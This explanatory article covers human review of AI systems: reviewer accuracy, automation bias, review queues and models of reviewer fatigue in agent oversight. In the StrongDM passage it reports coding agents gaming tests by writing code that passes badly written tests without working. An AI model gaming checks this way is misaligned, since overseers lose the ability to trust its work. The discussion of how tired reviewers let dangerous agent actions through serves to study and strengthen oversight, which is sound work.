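# Human review of AI systems: safety check or bottleneck, and what happens when models check one another

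## What human review is and why its value is disputed

Human review of an AI system means that a person examines what the system has produced or proposes to do, and can accept, change or reject it. For example, a doctor confirms or overrules a program's reading of a scan, or a programmer reads a change written by an AI model before it goes into a product. Regulators and employers ask for human review, and chatbot makers tell users to check the answers, because AI systems make mistakes that a person may notice. But AI systems now produce some kinds of work, especially software, faster than anyone can read it. Engineers, researchers and lawyers therefore disagree about whether review keeps errors from spreading or mainly delays work.

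Much of the dispute concerns agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a large language model inside a software loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have deleted a file by the time anyone notices its mistake.

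### Before, during and after

Review can come before an action, when the system stops at an approval gate until a person says yes or no. Reid and colleagues explain that in an agent, these gates can sit in the software that turns the model's output into actions, and that they help set how much the agent may do on its own. A person can also supervise the work as it runs, interrupting it if necessary, or inspect the result afterwards and correct or reverse what is wrong.

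Each has an obvious drawback. A gate prevents harm, but work stops each time it has to wait for approval. Supervision requires a person's attention for as long as the system runs. Inspection afterwards doesn't interrupt the work, but it comes too late to stop a payment that can't be reversed. Software teams have long combined inspection with a gate. A programmer submits a proposed change to the code base, called a pull request, and a colleague inspects the finished work before anyone can merge it.

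In practice, people combine review with other kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work. Their oversight included setting limits before giving the agent its task, planning with it, monitoring it as it ran and reviewing what it produced. Setting limits does not count as review here, because there is nothing yet to examine, but it affects how much someone must examine later. The developers aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect; some took passing test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers, so the interviews show what experienced people at a well-resourced firm do, not how common each practice is.

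### What it means to stabilise and to slow

Four quantities describe a review step. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker flags. Throughput is the number of items the checker reviews in a given time, and delay is the time between an item being finished and taking effect.

A review step *stabilises* a process if fewer faults leave the step than entered it, or if the remaining faults do less damage. It *slows* a process if finished work has to wait for a person. The same step can do both.

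Reducing errors matters most when models are coupled, meaning that one model's outputs become another's inputs or training data, because the next model can build on any error that gets through. One way to stop these errors is to have a person review a model's output before the next model uses it. Another is a cross-check, in which one model examines another's work. Much of the dispute is about how far cross-checks can replace human review.

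### An invented example

Suppose a system makes 1,000 outputs a day, of which 50 are faulty. One reviewer can read 400 outputs a day carefully, and she catches 80% of the faults she reads. If the faults are spread evenly, her 400 outputs contain 20 of them, and she stops 16 and misses 4. Someone must still decide what to do with the other 600 outputs.

| Policy | Faults caught that day | Faults released that day | Outputs still waiting |
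|---|---|---|---|
| She reads 400; the other 600 wait | 16 | 4 | 600 |
| She reads 400; the other 600 go out unread | 16 | 34 | 0 |
| She skims all 1,000 and catches 30% of the faults | 15 | 35 | 0 |

If the 600 outputs wait, review reduces faults but also causes delay. About 1% of the 384 outputs that go out are faulty, compared with 5% of those that came in. But 570 of the 600 outputs in the queue are sound, and the queue grows by another 600 every day. After five days it holds 3,000 outputs, which would take the reviewer seven and a half days to read carefully. The figure of 4 also slightly understates the faults released, because the 30 in the queue are only postponed. When the reviewer gets to them, she will catch 24 and release 6. Reviewing every output carefully would take two and a half reviewers and still let 10 faults through each day.

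The other two policies both clear the queue and catch almost the same share of faults. That share is the fraction of outputs read multiplied by the hit rate, so carefully reading 40% of outputs catches 32% of the faults, and skimming all of them catches 30%. With careful reading, anyone who checks the log can see that 600 outputs went out unread, but with skimming, every output that goes out has a person's approval, including the 35 faulty ones.

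The example leaves out false alarms. Suppose the reviewer, reading carefully, also wrongly flagged 5% of the 380 sound outputs in her daily 400. That would be 19 false alarms, more than the 16 real faults she catches, and someone would have to spend time on each.

### Why volume has made the question pressing

Programs can test code automatically and errors surface quickly, which, as Reid and colleagues point out, makes software unusually good material for training agents. In April, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of all new code at the company is now "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The share was 50% the previous autumn and 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Pichai does not say how closely the engineers read the code they approved.

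Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published higher figures. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's later filing for a stock-market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing also puts the daily volume of code per engineer at more than 45 times its 2024 level over the three months to the end of September. If engineers still read every line at their 2024 pace, each would have to spend more than 45 times as many hours reading.

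The filing does not define a "contribution", and no outside party has verified the internal data behind it, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. The rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counts. The June figure covers lines merged into production, but the company's leaders were already citing 90% or more at that time for a count that included scripts and experiments. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality. It also has a commercial interest in the figures, because it sells the coding agent. Still, even a much smaller increase would give reviewers more code than they could read at their old speed.

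Outside the AI companies, pull requests have increased more modestly, but people already complain about review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Asked about their organisations, 47% said they relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in these results.

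### The positions

The EU AI Act treats human review as a necessary safeguard for "high-risk" systems. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article does not assume that having a human overseer is enough, since it also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than it needs.

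Another common argument for keeping a human reviewer is that someone has to answer for the result. Article 14 is framed around risk and does not make this argument, but the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) does in *The Final Bottleneck*, where he also complains about delay. He observes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and that the reverse is now true. When work arrives faster than people can process it, the backlog grows. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote in February. One remedy is to restrict what comes in. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers have no reason to trust.

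Ronacher expects machines to review code before any person sees it, but he holds that review "cannot really be automated". In his view, machines cannot be accountable, so people need to understand what machines produce. He writes that he was already the bottleneck two years ago and will remain one for as long as he is accountable for the code.

Independent evidence supports the claim that review limits output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that agents raised coding productivity without a matching rise in finished software, and they attribute the gap to code review. Anthropic also calls human code review "a new bottleneck" in its own work. Neither shows that review is useless. In the invented example, the policy with the long queue also stops most faults from getting through.

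Another worry is that reviewing AI systems makes people worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, the user stops paying close attention to what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue. Over a longer period, she also does less of the underlying work herself and loses the skill she would need to spot a fault. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

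Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards smooth explanations and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. They present this loop as a possibility that no one has measured, and the paper bases its argument on other researchers' studies and users' own accounts.

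Some advocates of human review want to redesign it around the reviewer, with breaks, rotation, and known errors planted in the output to test whether she still catches them. They accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. They also doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise.

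Justin McCarthy, chief technology officer of the software company StrongDM, would remove the human reviewer. The rules for his AI team, given in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team still tests its code. At first it relied on ordinary tests, but the agents found ways to pass them without writing code that worked. A program that always returns "true", for example, passes a badly written test. The team then wrote scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code base so that an agent could not simply rewrite them to fit its code. A language model judges what share of the runs through these scenarios would probably satisfy a user. The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs.

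The case against human review rests on McCarthy's account of what happens when a model works repeatedly on the same program. Until late 2024, he says, errors accumulated until the program collapsed. With a new version of Claude released that October, long runs "began to compound correctness rather than error". If that is right and holds generally, the chain of machine steps stabilises itself and a human reader mostly adds delay. However, McCarthy is reporting his team's experience, and he gives no count of the faults that reached users. His story of the rigged tests also shows how important it is that the system being checked cannot tamper with the check.

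Even a very good hit rate would not settle who is responsible for what software does. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, now treats human code review as "an obstacle, not a safeguard", and argues that this upends how people assign that responsibility. Anthropic delegates a lot of its coding, but it does not go as far as McCarthy with its own models. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company's amended filing states that it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible.

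## How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

Reviewing AI outputs is a detection task, like screening bags at an airport. Most items are sound, a few are faulty, and the reviewer has to decide which to stop. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones and how suspicious an item must look before she flags it.

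In the simplest version of the theory, each item makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Faulty items arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some faults look harmless and some sound work looks odd. The reviewer flags any item that arouses more suspicion than a set threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between their averages in standard deviations, called d′, equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′.

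The reviewer in the invented example, with her hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 5%, has a d′ of about 2.5. With the same ability but a different threshold, her daily 400 outputs, 20 of them faulty, would turn out like this:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound outputs flagged (of 380) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 19 | 76 |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 16 | 19 |
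| High | 56% | 1% | 11 | 4 |

If the reviewer lowers her threshold, she catches three more faults but raises 57 more false alarms. To catch more faults with fewer false alarms, she needs a higher d′, which could come from more expertise or better evidence about each output.

She should set the threshold according to how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. To minimise the expected harm, she should flag an item when the evidence is at least *k* times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. The value of *k* is the number of sound items per faulty item, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss. If half the items are faulty and both mistakes are equally harmful, *k* is 1. If only 1% are faulty and the mistakes are still equally harmful, *k* is 99, and she should let most mildly suspicious items through. At that fault rate, *k* would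 be 1 only if a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Why people miss rare faults

People are therefore often right to flag less as faults become rarer, but they also do so when a miss could be disastrous. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated this low-prevalence effect with volunteers who searched cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

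Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of the scans, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, but knowing that no patient's treatment was at stake should, if anything, have made them less careful.

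False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, as a higher threshold would predict. On the bell-curve assumption, a shift of that size would have cut the hit rate only from 88% to about 83%, but it fell to 70%. The calculation is rough because the difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but it suggests that the radiologists also became worse at telling the two kinds of scan apart. Wolfe's group, in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, also considers the threshold an important part of the effect but not all of it.

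Mind wandering may explain some of the remaining misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and repeatedly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

Whether reviewers catch a fault depends on how rare that kind of fault is, as well as on the overall fault rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a programmer may keep catching an error she often sees in an AI model's code, such as a failure to handle empty input, but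 miss a kind of security hole she has never seen there.

These percentages may not apply to code or legal text, which reviewers read rather than scan. At the radiologists' miss rates, an AI system that is faulty 1% of the time would still release fewer faults than one that is faulty half the time (0.3 per 100 outputs, compared with 6). But review would catch a smaller share of the better system's faults, so a hit rate measured on an early, error-prone version may not hold for a later one.

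### How a suggestion changes the reviewer's judgement

Unlike a baggage screener, who starts with an unlabelled image, someone reviewing an AI system usually starts with its answer. This allows anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own view. The reviewer looks for something wrong with the answer instead of working the problem out herself, and stops if nothing stands out. She may then accept a wrong finding (an error of commission) or miss something because the system did not point it out (an error of omission). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* counts both as forms of automation bias.

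When an AI system marks an item "all clear", a reviewer needs stronger evidence before she flags a problem with it. If the system is usually right, this saves effort and may even improve her average accuracy. But it also makes her less suspicious of items the system has wrongly cleared.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They showed a suggested rating with each scan and said it came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 scans, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

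| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a scan was. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment had no condition in which the radiologists read scans without suggestions. The table therefore compares their accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions, and some of the difference comes from the help the correct ones gave. The system was also simulated, and its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later scans.

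In a pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her team had 10 readers interpret 60 mammogram cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases. When the tool wrongly marked a healthy scan, they did better than they had unaided, correctly clearing 39% of such scans instead of 21%. Readers can examine and dismiss a wrong mark, but no mark draws their attention to a cancer the tool missed. The tool's suggestions were wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

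An AI system's false marks can still mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI findings. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% as unremarkable with the AI findings and 63% without them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

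### Chatbots that give wrong answers

Unlike the computer aids radiologists have used for decades, chatbots give fluent explanations on almost any subject. In experiments released in 2026, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and access to a chatbot set to answer some correctly and others wrongly. The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive wrong answer that a little arithmetic would correct. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8%, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

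If we treat these participants as reviewers, they had a hit rate of about 20% and a false-alarm rate of about 7%, or a d′ of roughly 0.6, compared with 2.5 for the reviewer in the invented example. Across all the experiments, the 1,372 participants accepted 73.2% of the faulty answers and overruled 19.7%, according to Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when they got the answer wrong.

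Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as accepting the AI's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. But the participants were solving puzzles and had not been assigned to review the AI's work. In an experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and immediate feedback on each one. The share of faulty advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People could evidently have caught many more errors than they did without the bonus and feedback, but even with both, they still accepted most of the faulty advice.

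Evidence from professionals is less uniform. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis. But in a trial in working clinics, where a chatbot prepared patients for specialist appointments, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment, since their notes would also look the same if they had paid the chatbot little attention.

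### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer could miss many errors and still improve the final result, if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most resemble human review.

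On average, the human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation). They did much better than people working alone (*g* = +0.64). So AI helped people, but a company that cared only about the measured score would usually have done better using only the stronger of the two.

The average hides large differences between experiments. When people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss compared with the AI alone (−0.54). Two tasks from one of the pooled studies, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, illustrate this:

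| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

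The kind of task also mattered. Choosing between fixed options, which is close to what a person does at an approval gate, produced losses (−0.27). Creating something, such as a text or an image, produced gains (+0.19), but too few experiments covered this to distinguish the gain statistically from zero. Whether the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

The pooled experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before coding agents were common, but a trial from the following year fits the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians worked through written cases, and those with the model scored a median of 76%, against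 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group with conventional resources. Later trials have been somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a modest improvement on patient-care tasks in one trial, and signs of larger benefits where doctors had training in AI or a structured way of working with it.

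These results are strong evidence against the idea that a human check always makes an AI system more accurate, but weaker evidence against review as a safeguard. An average score gives harmless and fatal errors the same weight, so a reviewer who introduces several minor errors but prevents one disaster could lower the score and still be worth having.

### What happens to the reviewer's skill

Most of these experiments measure people over a few hours or days, whereas Bainbridge's irony of automation concerns a longer period. To take over when a machine fails, a person needs practised skill and an up-to-date understanding of the situation. People can lose track of the situation within an afternoon of passive monitoring, but their skill probably takes much longer to fade.

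A programmer supervising an agent can run into either problem. She may struggle to fix even a simple fault if she has not followed how the agent reached its design. If she is using the agent to work in an unfamiliar programming language, she may never acquire the skill.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss among doctors performing colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found growths less often after their clinics adopted it for routine use than before. This comes closer to Bainbridge's worry than a one-day experiment does, because the doctors had to work without an aid they had become used to. But the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the difference.

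Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence for their claim that oversight degrades the overseer. The studies they cite found that people take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. An early experiment found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. In the interviews described in the previous section, some developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Each finding is relevant to review, but brain connectivity doesn't measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, and a preference for flattery need not grow with use. The claim that these effects combine to make reviewers steadily worse at supervising agents is therefore an inference.

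The bonus experiment supports critics of that inference. If a few cents and instant feedback can double the share of errors people reject, people may still have much of the ability they seem to have lost, but not bother to use it. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents. They argue that agents are changing too fast, and that improvements in a model's reasoning can worsen some faults, such as inventing tools that do not exist. The bonus result also helps little in practice if employers don't provide the incentive. Few real reviewers learn within seconds whether they were right, and people may eventually lose a skill they don't use.

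### Conditions under which review works

Reviewers do best when they have information that does not come from the system they are checking. The simplest way to get it is to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which prevents anchoring. They have to do the work themselves, which takes time, so this method suits a few important decisions better than many routine ones. When reviewing an agent, they can compare its summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. An explanation from the same model is a poor substitute for independent information because it may contain the same mistake.

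A reviewer also needs enough time, but forcing people to wait before answering has not eliminated the low-prevalence effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Becker and colleagues instead planted known targets throughout the task and told people afterwards whether they had found them. This improved detection of the real targets without a significant rise in false alarms, but the benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones. Planted errors could therefore keep a reviewer alert to familiar faults while doing little for unfamiliar ones. An earlier version of the method, which grouped the known targets in bursts, did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

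Saving time can also reduce detections. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut radiologists' reading time by 38% and raised their specificity, the share of healthy scans they cleared, by 28%. But their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell by 7%. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall. Fatigue from reviewing a high volume of cases is another drawback.

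Expertise has the best experimental support of any of these conditions. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, and in the pooled experiments people added accuracy where they were already better than the AI. But the expertise must match the task. An experienced programmer reviewing code in a language she barely knows may be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

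Finally, a reviewer who spots a fault must be able to refuse the output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires this power for high-risk systems, but a reviewer may hesitate to use it if her employer rewards her for how many items she clears. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing such targets and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. Their proposal rests mostly on common sense, because the experiments above tested whether people noticed errors, and the participants had no manager waiting for the work.

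## How review turns into a bottleneck

In the invented example, 1,000 outputs a day went to a reviewer who could read 400, so a backlog was certain. But a queue can also form when a reviewer is fast enough to keep up on average, because work arrives unevenly. If five items come in together on Monday morning, she can't use the idle hours she had the previous Friday to read them.

### How waiting time grows

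Suppose that finished work arrives at random moments, on average λ items a day, and that one reviewer can get through an average of μ items a day. Let W be the mean time, in days, between an item's arrival and its release. Since λ items arrive each day and each stays for W days, a newly arrived item has on average λW others ahead of it. The reviewer needs 1/μ of a day for each of those and another 1/μ for the new item, so W = (λW + 1)/μ. Rearranged, this gives

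W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula assumes that review times vary so much that a half-read item takes as long to finish, on average, as a fresh one. For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day, it gives these figures:

| Items arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time until release | Mean number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
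| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, the workload grows by less than a fifth, but the delay quadruples to two days. Reading still takes a tenth of a day, and the other 1.9 days are spent waiting. At 10 arrivals a day the queue has no stable length, because the reviewer can never make up the time she lost when there was nothing to read.

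A reviewer needs idle time to keep the queue short, so keeping her busy 95% of the time leads to long waits, even though a manager might consider that a good use of her time. If every review took the same time, the waits would halve. They get longer when work arrives in bursts, as when agents finish a night's work and submit it all in the morning.

Finding faults also adds to the reviewer's workload. If she sends back a fifth of what she reads, and the repaired items return to her queue, 8 new items a day become 8/(1 − 0.2) = 10 reviews a day, and she can no longer keep up. A more lenient reviewer would release the same 8 items in half a day.

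When a reviewer is working near capacity, small changes in her speed have a large effect on delays. With 9.5 arrivals a day, raising her pace from 10 items a day to 11 cuts the mean delay from two days to two-thirds of a day. Better tools might give her that extra 10%, but reading a little less carefully would too.

### Why faster writing speeds up delivery so little

Even without a queue, the steps that stay slow limit how much a faster step can speed up the whole job. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. If one step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

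Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver software, and that deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and releasing take the rest. Writing the code ten times faster would make delivery 1.37 times as fast. If writing the code took no time at all, delivery would be 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast, so a ten-day job would still take seven days. If review took two of the original ten days, its share of the delivery time would rise from 20% to 29%, although the reviewer is no slower.

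Amdahl's formula assumes that the other steps take as long as they did before. If the reviewer needs five days instead of two because she didn't see the code being written and must work out what it does, the whole gain disappears. Faster writers also start their next job sooner, which raises the arrival rate λ and lengthens the queue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much approval gates slow work. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before running commands or changing files. Among business customers, those who replaced these prompts with an automated check ship about 25% more pull requests. By Amdahl's formula, a gain of that size would mean that the prompts had taken up a fifth of the time. But customers chose whether to switch, and the most enthusiastic users may have switched first, so the prompts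 may have taken less time than that.

### What overloaded reviewers do

A reviewer who can't keep up can let the work wait, skim it or let it through unread. Her choice probably depends on who suffers from the delay. When a programmer submits a pull request to a colleague, the programmer waits and the colleague has her own work to do, so requests pile up. At a permission prompt, the user is both the reviewer and the person waiting. Each careful reading delays her own project, which gives her a reason to skim or to turn the prompts off.

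Many users of Claude Code have at least partly turned off its permission checks. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had exempted programs such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python script can do nearly anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

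These settings do not prove that users were overloaded. Some may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the commands were harmless, or they may have been working on something they would not mind losing. But someone who exempts Python to avoid being asked about a test script may not realise how much else she has allowed.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Asking for more reviews could make a system less safe if reviewers run out of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. A coding agent proposes actions, and a program called a guard gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate.

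Turan, an independent researcher, assumes that the reviewer's reliability *r*, her chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews ℓ she has done:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

She catches every dangerous action in her first C reviews, where C is her capacity. After that, her reliability falls by the slope, 0.02, with each review until it reaches the floor r_min, 0.2. With a capacity of 50, she is 80% reliable at her 60th review and 40% reliable at her 80th, and from the 90th onwards she stops only one dangerous action in five.

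A dangerous action can therefore get past if the guard lets it run, or if the guard escalates it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Suppose a dangerous action is the 60th to reach the reviewer. If the guard had let ten earlier harmless actions run without asking her, this one would have been the 50th, and she would certainly have stopped it.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, which he had weighted towards hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. He counted the last two groups, a total of 83 actions, as dangerous.

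| Reviewer's capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, about 32 of the 83 dangerous actions get through if the guard escalates everything, and about 18 if it escalates 72%. Turan assigned a penalty of 50 to running an action that the guard should have blocked and a penalty of 1 to a needless escalation. With a perfect reviewer who never tires, however, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

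These percentages come from a simulation with no human reviewers. As Turan says, the result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. It also depends on the guard having some ability to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. If the guard picked actions at random, escalating more of them would always stop more dangerous actions in this model, because even the exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of those she sees. The advice to escalate less therefore applies only if the guard is good enough at choosing which actions not to escalate.

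The labels are also one person's judgement. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' κ = 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe, so the number of dangerous actions let through depends heavily on whose labels are used. By Turan's own labels, two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, presumably a far higher share than a programmer meets in an ordinary day.

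### Where the idea came from

Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to FALCON, a system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) published two months earlier in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. FALCON belongs to research on learning to defer, in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to leave to a human expert. Most earlier methods treated the expert's accuracy as constant throughout the day.

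In FALCON, the expert's accuracy rises briefly as she warms up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. On one example curve for a 100-case session, it starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after five cases, falls to 96% after 20 and 77% after 50, and eventually levels off near 70%. Only the cases she handles tire her, and she does not recover until the next session.

FALCON takes as input each new case and the number of cases the expert has already reviewed. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the combined accuracy of program and expert while limiting the expert's workload. It can then send the expert a hard case early in the session but handle an equally hard one itself later, when the expert may be tired. In tests on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue, FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignored fatigue, whatever share of the cases went to the expert.

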